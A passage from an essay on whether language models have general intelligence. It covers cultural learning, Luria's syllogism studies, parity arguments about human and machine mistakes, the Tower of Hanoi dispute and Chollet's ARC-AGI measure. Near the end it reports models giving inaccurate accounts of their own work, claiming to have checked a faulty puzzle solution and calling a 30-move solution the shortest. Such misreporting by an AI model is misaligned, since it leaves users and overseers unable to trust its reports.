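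Suppose the four places are the North Pole and three points on the equator, each a quarter of the way round the world from the next. The first and third points are 20,000 km apart. The second is 10,000 km from both, so on a flat map it has to be exactly halfway between them. The pole is also 10,000 km from both, so it has to be at the same spot. But the pole and the second point are 10,000 km apart, so no flat map can show all these distances to scale.

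Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about a modern scientist. Someone who had forgotten only that the Earth is round would still know about gravity and time zones, and would be puzzled the first time they phoned Australia at noon and found it was night there. Yixing had none of that knowledge. If the scientist lacked it too, we would have little reason to expect them to rediscover the Earth's shape quickly.

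## How much of human generality belongs to culture?

People learn most of what they know from others, including that the Earth is round. There are two possible explanations for why our species achieves so much. One is that each human brain is a powerful general learner. The other is that the brain is a fairly ordinary learner, and people do well because earlier generations supply them with tools, concepts and habits. Everyone agrees that both brains and culture contribute, but the balance between them affects what we should compare a machine with.

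### A powerful learner in every head

Yudkowsky gives the first explanation in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Five million years ago, he writes, predators had teeth and claws, and their prey had shells, horns and poisons. Our ancestors had only soft fingers, and anyone watching would have thought it absurd that their descendants would set off nuclear explosions or alter DNA. Yet "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". He locates this trick in the human brain.

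The psychologist Pinker, in *The cognitive niche*, explains how such an ability could have evolved. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences against being eaten. Other animals take many generations to evolve a way round a new defence, but people can invent a trap, or a way to remove a plant's poison, within a lifetime. Pinker thinks this way of living depends on reasoning about causes, cooperation with people outside the family, and language, each of which makes the others more useful.

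Pinker's example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance, then smoke the animal out with slow-burning material from old termite nests. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described one hunt in which the men dug several holes and found nothing. One of them then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo. Pinker says that the hunters had inherited some of these methods and improvised others, so the story gives some support to both culture and individual reasoning as explanations.

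Pinker argues that people can reason about subjects as far from hunting as physics by reusing their ideas about space and force. For example, we say that a messenger went to Istanbul and that an inheritance went to Fred. Some of the reasoning carries over with the words, since the messenger is now in Istanbul and wasn't before, and Fred now has the money and didn't before. If Pinker is right, a mind that evolved for a few practical subjects can extend itself to many others, which partly answers LeCun's claim that human minds are specialised. But Pinker doesn't think this comes easily. He says that in most times and places people have had exact words only for "one", "two" and "many", and that "some humans" had to invent modern science before the rest could learn it.

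### Explorers who starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends the second explanation in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. He had already argued for it with two colleagues in *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011). They accept that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, but say that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat.

They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. You would need a parka of caribou skins, preferably from animals killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. To make your boots waterproof, you would need a special double stitch and a bone needle that makes a hole narrower than the thread. There are no trees, so you would have to carve a stone lamp and burn seal fat in it. To get the fat, you would have to find a seal's breathing hole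 under the snow and stand still over it in the dark, perhaps for hours.

Sir John Franklin's British expedition set out in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years, and became trapped in the ice off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When the food ran short, the men tried to walk out, and all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs. His whole crew survived both winters.

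The comparison isn't quite fair to Franklin's men. There were more than a hundred of them, while Amundsen had six companions and the Netsilik lived in small groups. Even expert hunters might have struggled to feed so large a crew. The men's own culture had also taught them to sail and navigate, but it was little use for catching seals. Their deaths show how slowly people improvise when they have to replace a whole way of life at once.

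The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence, because they already knew their surroundings. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears. People remembered these tools but could not make them again, and for about 40 years they could not hunt caribou or catch many of the fish in nearby streams. They took up the tools again as soon as migrants from Baffin Island brought them in about 1862.

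### Improvement without understanding

Boyd and colleagues argue that culture would leave a population no better off if its only benefit were that copying takes less effort than working things out. Suppose a hunter who works out the local methods gains 10 units of food but uses up 4 in learning, which leaves 6. Someone who copies the hunter gains 10 and uses up none, so copying spreads. As copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and some of the methods they pick up are out of date because the game or the weather has changed. The copiers' average falls until it is also 6, and everyone is as well off as before copying began.

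Culture has to improve what people know as well as spread it. It can do both if people copy only when a problem is too hard for them, or if each generation inherits a good bow and makes it slightly better. A hunter who copies one neighbour's bow and another's way of plaiting the sinew may end up with a better weapon than either neighbour has, without inventing anything or knowing why it works.

Boyd and colleagues describe how hunters in West Greenland learned to shoot from kayaks, which tended to veer off course while they took aim. In 1824 a hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern to imitate a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made cruder copies and hid them underwater out of embarrassment. They found that this made the kayak steady enough to shoot from.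 This was partly luck, but Reimer had identified the problem, thought of a device that might solve it and tested two versions, which is the kind of reasoning Pinker has in mind.

People also follow useful customs that they can't explain. Women in some Fijian communities avoid certain sea creatures during pregnancy, which protects them from poisoning, but they give quite different reasons for it. Children seem ready to learn customs like these. When an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some pointless steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. The chimpanzees open the box more efficiently, but copying every step is safer when learning to prepare a food that is poisonous if a step is left out.

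### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, young children should beat apes at every kind of problem. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each took the same 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours in total. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger quantity. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze.

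| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

In one learning task, an experimenter showed children and apes how to get food out of a tube. The children copied the demonstration, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007). Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that most of our other mental advantages develop later through using those skills.

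The physical scores are weaker evidence than the social ones. An animal could sometimes succeed by guessing in nine of the ten physical tasks but in only two of the six social ones, which would tend to make the species look more alike on the physical side. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely like apes on the tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. A test that can't distinguish apes from monkeys or ravens may also miss a real difference between apes and children. The children also did better than both apes on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

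The gap in learning by watching is too large to explain away like this. It also complicates the choice between "general" and "specialised", since an animal that specialises in learning from others can pick up almost anything they know.

### Luria's villagers

Culture might also supply ways of reasoning. *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes* (Khan, 2014) describes how Luria went to Soviet Central Asia in 1931 and 1932 to look for evidence of this. The government was moving farmers into collectives and opening schools, so Luria could compare villagers who had never been to school with neighbours who had recently had a little education. His team talked with people in tea houses and around campfires, and presented problems as if they were riddles.

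In one problem, villagers heard that bears in the snowy far north are always white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and were asked what colour the bears there were. A 37-year-old villager replied that there were different sorts of bears and that he had only seen a black one. When the interviewer repeated the problem, he said, "We always speak only of what we see". People with some education answered "white" immediately.

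In *The Making of Mind*, Luria concluded that the unschooled villagers had not learned to use syllogisms to draw conclusions, although they reasoned very well about matters that directly concerned them. Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's book on the expeditions, suggests instead that the villagers already had these ways of thinking, and that those with some education had learned to apply them to a new kind of conversation.

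The transcripts give Cole some support. In Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations*, the linguist Mark Liberman and his readers discuss a villager who was told that there were no camels in Germany and that a certain city was in Germany. Asked whether the city had camels, he said that it probably did, because Kazakhs or Kirghiz would live in a large city. He reasoned soundly from what he knew of cities and so avoided the interviewer's premise. One reader suggests that the villagers saw strangers from Moscow asking trick questions and, like sensible witnesses in court, stuck to what they had seen. Even the man who wouldn't discuss white bears was reasoning from a general rule. He spoke only of what he had seen, and he hadn't seen those bears.

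An experiment reported in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* supports this reading. The experimenters gave similar problems to illiterate adults who had never been to school and to adults with limited schooling. When given little prompting, both groups relied on their own experience, as Luria's villagers had. When the experimenters asked them to imagine that the premises were about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises.

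The unschooled adults therefore had the logical ability that Luria thought they lacked. School seems to give people the habit of accepting a stranger's premise for the sake of argument, without having to imagine another planet first. Gaining this habit is a smaller change than gaining logic itself, but anyone who studies mathematics or law needs it constantly.

### A new language in Nicaragua

Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua rarely met one another and used home-made gestures with their families. A special school that opened in Managua in 1977 brought many deaf children together. The teachers focused on teaching spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success. The children combined their gestures into a shared system, and younger children who learned it from them developed it into a full language, with a grammar that no adult had taught them.

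In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek published an experiment in which deaf Nicaraguans retold a cartoon that included a cat rolling down a steep street. When hearing Nicaraguans described such events with gestures, they showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement. The deaf people who had joined the deaf community earliest mostly did the same. Those who had arrived later, as young children, mostly made one sign for rolling and then another for descending. These children had improved on the language they were learning, because signers can combine separate signs with others to describe new events.

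This is the best evidence here that the human mind is itself a powerful learner. Pinker makes the general point that people can create and share new words and rules without a long-established community to learn from. But the children needed one another. Deaf people who grow up without other signers invent gestures with some structure, but not a full language.

Other abilities seem to need more than a powerful learner. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned neither the new sign language nor Spanish. They had jobs and used money, but when asked to lay out as many objects as they had been shown, they were reliable only up to about three. They lived among people who counted every day, but they hadn't learned the number words or invented a substitute.

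### One person or the whole species?

Yudkowsky's essay cites the footprints on the Moon as evidence of what a human brain can do. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and none of them could have built the rocket alone. If human generality is largely collective, it is unfair to count the Moon landing against a language model, because that compares one program with a whole civilisation. A fairer comparison would be between one model and one person, or between human institutions and many models given laboratories and years to work. Tests that combine many people's answers into one human score have the same problem on a smaller scale.

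Comparing a model with an individual can also be unfair to the individual. A model that can discuss tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese poetry has learned from the writing of millions of people. It has more breadth than any one person partly because it has taken in more of the culture, so its breadth alone doesn't show that it is a better learner.

If Henrich is even half right, most of what any of us can do is borrowed from other people, so a machine's dependence on human text does not by itself set its intelligence apart from ours. A mathematician who had grown up without number words would probably not have got as far as arithmetic. But people can inherit parts of a culture that a model trained only on text misses. A Netsilik girl learned to sew boots by watching, trying and having someone correct her, and much of that skill may never have been written down.

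The obvious reply is that people also made the culture they learn from. No older species left them a body of knowledge, whereas language models learn from what people had already written. Deaf children with no shared language created one within a generation, while an untrained language model produces gibberish.

Most of us add very little to what our species has made, so it would be a mistake to credit each person with all of it. But the reply depends only on ordinary people being able to add to a culture as well as absorb it, and the children in Managua suggest that they can. Those children were not chosen for their talent, and they still created something nobody had taught them. The reply would separate people from machines only if machines couldn't do this too, and we can't find that out by asking where their training came from.

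## Do human mistakes excuse machine mistakes?

When a chatbot makes a foolish mistake, its defenders often reply that people make the same one. This is a parity argument, meaning that it asks us to treat two cases alike unless someone can point to a relevant difference. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. People make mistakes of this kind.
2. People have general intelligence.
3. So a mind can make mistakes of this kind and still have general intelligence.
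4. So a mistake of this kind doesn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence.

LeCun would reject the second premise. Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, as long as "show" means "prove". But a mistake can be evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence without proving it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often minds with and without general intelligence make the mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of minds with general intelligence fail Wason's card problem, and 95% of minds without it do. Learning that a machine had failed would then tell us almost nothing. If only 1% of the first group but 50% of the second would walk to the car wash and leave the car at home, a machine's recommendation to walk would be much stronger evidence, because that mistake is 50 times as common among minds without general intelligence. The argument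 therefore protects machines only against mistakes that people make fairly often.

The words "of this kind" cause another difficulty, because the same wrong answer can have different causes. A tired accountant and a faulty calculator might both give 54 for 7 × 8, but sleep would help only the accountant.

### The devil's case against humanity

In Scott Alexander's 2025 dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, God defends humanity against the devil Iblis, who applies several complaints about AI to people. Iblis has found a man who can't see that two things weighing a pound each weigh the same, apparently because the word "bricks" misled him. He asks a woman with a PhD to draw a map of Europe from memory and mocks the result. He complains that people who hear a story about a surgeon assume the surgeon is a man, even when the story makes sense only if the surgeon is the patient's mother. He reports that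 people become far more willing to do harm when an authority figure tells them to, and calls this a jailbreak, the term for a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules.

God replies much as an AI company would, saying that a man who failed an unfamiliar maths problem had no scratchpad and could hold only about seven things in mind, that another question was ambiguous, and that one embarrassing example came from an obsolete version. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the imaginary discussion, then raises his complaint that a mind with so many facts ought to make more discoveries. For example, English speakers put size before colour and colour before origin, as in "little blue Italian cap", yet most have never noticed the rule.

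The jokes work because we already know that people can think, so when a person fails we look for an excuse. We can't assume this about a machine when the question is whether it can think. Iblis also has a better argument than any of his examples. He says God can find an excuse for each failure, but the best explanation for all of them together is that humans are "obligate bullshitters". More excuses wouldn't answer this, and God instead points to language, mathematics and ethics. A defender of machines likewise needs evidence of what machines can do.

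### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) offer that evidence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They require breadth across subjects and real skill within them, but not perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike way of thinking, because no individual person is perfect or has mastered everything, and the human brain is only one possible design.

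Chen and colleagues then collect evidence at three levels, which Erika Johnson summarises for the University of California. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading language models had reached the first two levels. They say we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without looking inside their heads.

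When someone answers unfamiliar questions sensibly across many subjects, the best explanation is usually that they are intelligent, and no single test has to settle it. Chen and colleagues argue that we should make the same inference to the best explanation about machines. They use the parity argument to answer the objection that machines make false statements, since people also have false memories and confidently assert things that never happened, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

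Chen and colleagues also have a good reply to critics who say that a mind without a body can't have general intelligence. They answer that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But in the discussion on Daily Nous, Daniel Story notices a tension between defining general intelligence by the tasks humans can do and calling it biased to include the ones that need a body. Chen and colleagues could answer that moving around isn't a cognitive task, though psychologists who study how people catch a ball might disagree.

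Their reply about learning is weaker. Critics object that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues respond that someone who took ten years to master chess is as good a player as someone who took one. The two players are equally skilled, but Chollet would say the faster learner is more intelligent. The reply therefore defends the breadth of machines' abilities but doesn't settle whether they learn efficiently. *Turing cycles* similarly criticizes the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the right answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

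### Does it matter how the machine was made?

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) argues that the comment begs the question. Feser separates what it would be for a machine to have intelligence from how we could find out that it does. The distinction matters because good behaviour may be our best evidence of intelligence without being what intelligence consists of. If so, the same behaviour could be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another.

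The philosopher Tim Maudlin develops this point on Daily Nous. In a grocery shop, he needs only a quick look to tell that something is a fruit. If he learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations, and that the shop might stock them, a quick look would no longer be enough. He thinks we should be similarly careful with a computer that engineers built to answer as people do. We know that another person has a human brain and grew up among people, and using that knowledge isn't a bias.

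Maudlin also argues that a large enough lookup table could hold a perfect conversation without being intelligent. This shows that conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, but no real machine could converse this way. If each word in a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10^100 possible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table couldn't exist. He adds that language models have now shown that a much smaller system can converse without intelligence, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent.

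In *AI and the human mind*, a reply also published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that language models are less mysterious than human minds. He says we don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, so intelligence is the only explanation we have for it. We know how language models work because engineers built them to predict text, and he says this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did.

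This standard is too strict. Some mechanism fully accounts for any machine's behaviour, and most scientists think the same is true of a person's. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. We also can't infer how a program predicts text from the fact that developers trained it to, any more than we can infer how a person solves a syllogism from the fact that evolution produced the brain.

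Vannacci and Maudlin are still right that a machine's origin is relevant. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may repeat a sensible answer without doing the reasoning that first led someone to it. It may repeat human mistakes in the same way. To find out whether people and machines fail for the same reasons, researchers have to test both on new problems and compare their errors in detail.

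### Logic problems that mislead people and machines

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested people and five early language models for content effects, which are changes in how well a person or model reasons when the subject changes but the logic stays the same. In one of their examples, the premises are that all students read and that some readers also write essays, and the conclusion is that some students must write essays.

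Many people accept the argument that if all students are readers and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". Neither version is valid, since the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students. The models showed the same bias. They were also less confident about the problems that people took longer to answer, even after the researchers controlled for how believable the content was and whether the answer was right.

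On new versions of Wason's task, people and models had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so guessing would give the right pair one time in six. People as a group did no better than chance, and the models generally beat them. Both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones.

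People's and models' wrong answers were less alike. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentioned, or two cards from the same half of the rule. The models made both errors less often, but more often paired a number card with the useless letter card, which is the K in Wason's original problem. This is only weak evidence that the errors have different causes, because some of the models' errors became more humanlike when the researchers scored the answers another way.

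Lampinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might share our bias. The models may have copied bad inferences from human writing. Or they may have acquired the bias as people did, because most of what we read and hear is believable, so using what we already believe usually helps. The parity argument is stronger if the second explanation is right, because the machine's mistake would then come from a usually sensible method rather than from imitation.

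In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn against inferring a shared mechanism from similar results. One of their case studies suggests that a visual reasoning task may not need the feedback connections that earlier researchers had thought necessary. People may use such connections for a task that a machine can do without them.

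### Newer models on the same problems

Later models do much better on these tasks, though not equally well on all of them. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 160 versions of Wason's problem. Half used rules about what someone must or must not do, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". The other half used arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. These are some of the scores when the models saw no worked examples first:

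| Model | "Must" rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning model) | 100% | 70% |

Even the weakest model does about as well on arbitrary rules as people do on Wason's original problem. The two reasoning models do far better, although three-quarters of the rules contained a "not", which makes the problem harder. Like people, they still do much worse on arbitrary rules than on other rules.

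Abe and colleagues used the negated rules to look for matching bias, the human tendency to choose the cards that a rule mentions and ignore any "not". The results broadly fitted this bias, except that when the reasoning models chose an unnecessary card for an arbitrary rule, they more often chose one the rule didn't mention. These errors were fairly rare, but they are the opposite of the usual human ones. So although the best models in the study had a humanlike pattern of difficulty, they didn't always make humanlike errors.

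The strongest models show almost no belief bias on syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares problems in which logic and belief agree with problems in which they conflict. The small model Llama 3.2 3B got 82% right when they agreed and 35% when they conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100% and almost 99%. The 24 students whom Evans, Barston and Pollard tested in 1983 averaged 92% and 27%. The students' problems were different, so the comparison is rough, but Gemini's belief bias is too small to need excusing by comparison with people.

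How the models work internally may help explain why some improved so much. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues traced which parts of language models process syllogisms. They found reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content but are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world. This resembles a person who knows the logic but is distracted by the conclusion. It suggests a failure of performance that further training could reduce.

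### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 a team at Apple started a much louder argument with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder, including the Tower of Hanoi. They gave the models 25 attempts at each puzzle size and used a program to check every move.

On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models pulled ahead, and on the hardest both kinds scored close to zero. With the Tower of Hanoi, scores collapsed at about eight discs. As the reasoning models approached their limit, they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Most surprisingly, they did no better when the researchers gave them a procedure for solving the puzzle that they only had to follow.

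Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls it "an error-ridden joke", and Lawsen has admitted that it began as a joke. Its objections still deserve separate answers, because one of them is plainly right.

Some versions of Apple's river-crossing puzzle were impossible. Actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, there is no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the test to fewer pairs. They point out that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

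Lawsen's objection about length is less convincing. Language models can write only a limited amount in one answer, and Lawsen quotes one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". But Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, the words or pieces of words that models write. Eight discs need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the main models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move in the eight-disc puzzle typically came around move 40. A model that is limiting the length of its answer should leave the list unfinished rather than make an illegal move early on.

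A constant rate of careless slips doesn't explain these results. Lawsen notes that a system that gets 99.99% of its tokens right has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 in a row without a mistake, and people who copy long lists by hand have the same problem. But if a model made a wrong move once in every 40 on average, it would finish the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished it nearly every time, so its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, even though each move was no harder to work out.

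Lawsen's last objection is that the models knew the solution. When asked for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one. Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics. Marcus replies that a model may only be retrieving code from the web, and compares it with a student who uses software in an exam meant to test whether they understand integration. The comparison is fair if the model has only copied the code. But someone who could write the program unaided would understand the puzzle better than someone who could only move the discs.

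Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found evidence for each side. When they used only river crossings that have a solution, the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time so that the length of the answer couldn't cause the failure, but the model still started to fail at about eight discs. Two copies working together did even worse and often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

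By November 2025, a system of language models called MAKER had solved the puzzle with 20 discs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how it divided the work into small parts and got all 1,048,575 moves right. The eight-disc limit applied to single models of early 2025 working in a particular way, and systems built from such models could exceed it.

### Fair tests for people and machines

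Apple's team didn't test any people, so its results can't show that people would have done better. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus quotes Iman Mirzadeh, one of the team's lead researchers, as saying that the models' reasoning didn't look logical, since it didn't improve when the models were told what to do. Mirzadeh adds that the team wasn't arguing that humans have no limits. Marcus says that people who fail the puzzle often do so for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a computer with gigabytes of it.

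Chaz Firestone, the psychologist who urged researchers to separate competence from performance, suggested three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for example by blurring an image that contains details too faint for people to see. They can give people the machine's limits, for example by making them choose from the same fixed list of answers. Or they can give people and machines different versions of a task that test the same ability, as when psychologists taught a chimpanzee signs because it couldn't speak.

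A person solving the Tower of Hanoi usually has the discs on the table, so they can see the position instead of having to remember it. The models Apple tested had to write out every move. To give people the same limits, as these rules require, we would have to take away the discs and ask them to write out 255 moves. Many would make a mistake and some would give up, which would make the models' failure look more ordinary.

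Alternatively, we could keep track of the position for the model, as real discs do for a person. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues came close to this by starting each request from the position the model had reached, and the model still failed. A person with real discs can solve the puzzle by alternating between two moves. First they move the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction and going back to the first peg after the last. Then they make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. At five seconds a move, eight discs would take just over 20 minutes. Most patient adults could probably do it, so this fairer test seems to favour people over the models of 2025, although none of these studies checked whether people could.

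If the aim is to solve the puzzle by any means, both people and the model should have a computer. The model can then write a program to solve it, which most people can't do. Whether the model's mistakes are excusable therefore depends on which ability the test is meant to measure.

Test conditions can also unfairly favour people. van Duijn and colleagues note that human participants often receive instructions and practice trials, while models get the question with no preparation. A model may also fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, people clicked on Wason's cards one at a time before confirming their choice, while the models had to name both cards at once with no chance to revise.

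### When the excuse works

The parity argument refutes the claim that one silly mistake proves a machine can't reason. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* denies that AGI has arrived. It accepts that language models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, but argues that success on individual tasks isn't enough to establish general intelligence. If that is right, failure on an individual task can't be enough to rule it out.

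The argument is much weaker when people don't make the mistake, or make it and quickly recover. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* collects examples from models of 2024 and early 2025. On a sliding puzzle with labelled pieces and three empty squares, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had checked its solution several times, but one piece disappeared halfway through and later came back. When shown the faulty move, the model replaced it with another illegal one. GPT-4.5 described a 30-move solution as the shortest after "careful consideration", although 15 moves were enough. OpenAI's o1 kept losing at noughts and crosses to the same strategy in one conversation.

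The author compares some of these failures with a lapse of their own. During a power cut, they thought they could play a video game until the electricity came back, but realised the problem before finishing the thought. The initial mistake resembles the car wash answer. This kind of self-correction was missing from the sliding puzzle, where the model claimed to have checked its answer and the check had found nothing.

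But the same models could sometimes do better with very little help. When the author began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable method, then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. Here Claude looks more like Wason's students, who could follow the right reasoning but didn't think of it, than like someone who lacks the ability.

A mind can be general and still make stubborn mistakes. Some of Wason's students kept their answers even after seeing what was wrong with them, and having plenty of time didn't help the others. A mistake that persists despite time, hints and correction is good evidence that a person or machine lacks some competence. How much this counts against general intelligence depends on how many tasks need that competence. Trouble with Wason's four-card problem affects little else in life, but a mind that can't tell whether it has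 checked its own work will have trouble with almost any long task.

More thinking doesn't remove every fault in newer models either. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with specious numbers swayed three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B about as much as sources with a plausible method, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. Such numbers may sway people just as easily, but without a human comparison we can't say whether the parity argument applies.

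*BrainBench* (2026) asks trick questions that depend on common sense. On those with an unstated physical requirement, like the car wash puzzle, the older GPT-4o Mini got none right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 73%. But on questions involving negation and exceptions, GPT-4o Mini scored highest, with 73%, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored lowest, with 47%, despite extra time to think. Each score appears to come from only about 15 answers, so this reversal may be partly chance. If it is real, it is odd by human standards, because we don't expect a much cleverer person to be worse at noticing exceptions.

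When a machine makes an error that no person would make, we can't excuse it by saying that people make it too, but the error doesn't prove that the machine lacks general intelligence. A mind could be general and still have strengths and weaknesses very unlike ours, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "strange intelligence". The essay on surprising failures concludes more strongly that these models can't handle real novelty. Its author says that no later success on the same puzzles would change their mind, because developers could train models to solve them. That is a good reason to distrust those particular puzzles. But solving an unfamiliar puzzle without having been trained on it has to count in a machine's favour if failing one counts against it.

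## Can machines pick up unfamiliar tasks as people do?

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, and created the ARC-AGI tests to measure it. He compares using a skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. The latest test, ARC-AGI-3, compares how many moves people and machines need to master unfamiliar games. In March 2026 the best language models scored under 1% on it, and by November one of them had scored 100%.

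### Chollet's measure

In Chollet's definition, a system's intelligence is its average score over some range of tasks. In simplified form, the score for each task is:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is how well the system does it after learning. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. Suppose a fast learner picks up everything useful in the first 10 rounds of practice and a slow learner needs 100. Chollet counts only 10 rounds for the fast learner, even if it practices for all 100, and 100 for the slow one.

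Chollet defines a system's prior knowledge as the share of the solution it had before it started. He measures this using the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do for the complexity of an environment. Suppose the shortest program that does the task well is 1,000 bits long. If producing that program from the initial system takes only 700 more bits, the system's prior knowledge is 0.3.

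Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing if we had both the original system and the simplest method that worked during training. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and is also "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, so preparing for new situations can require remembering more than past situations did.

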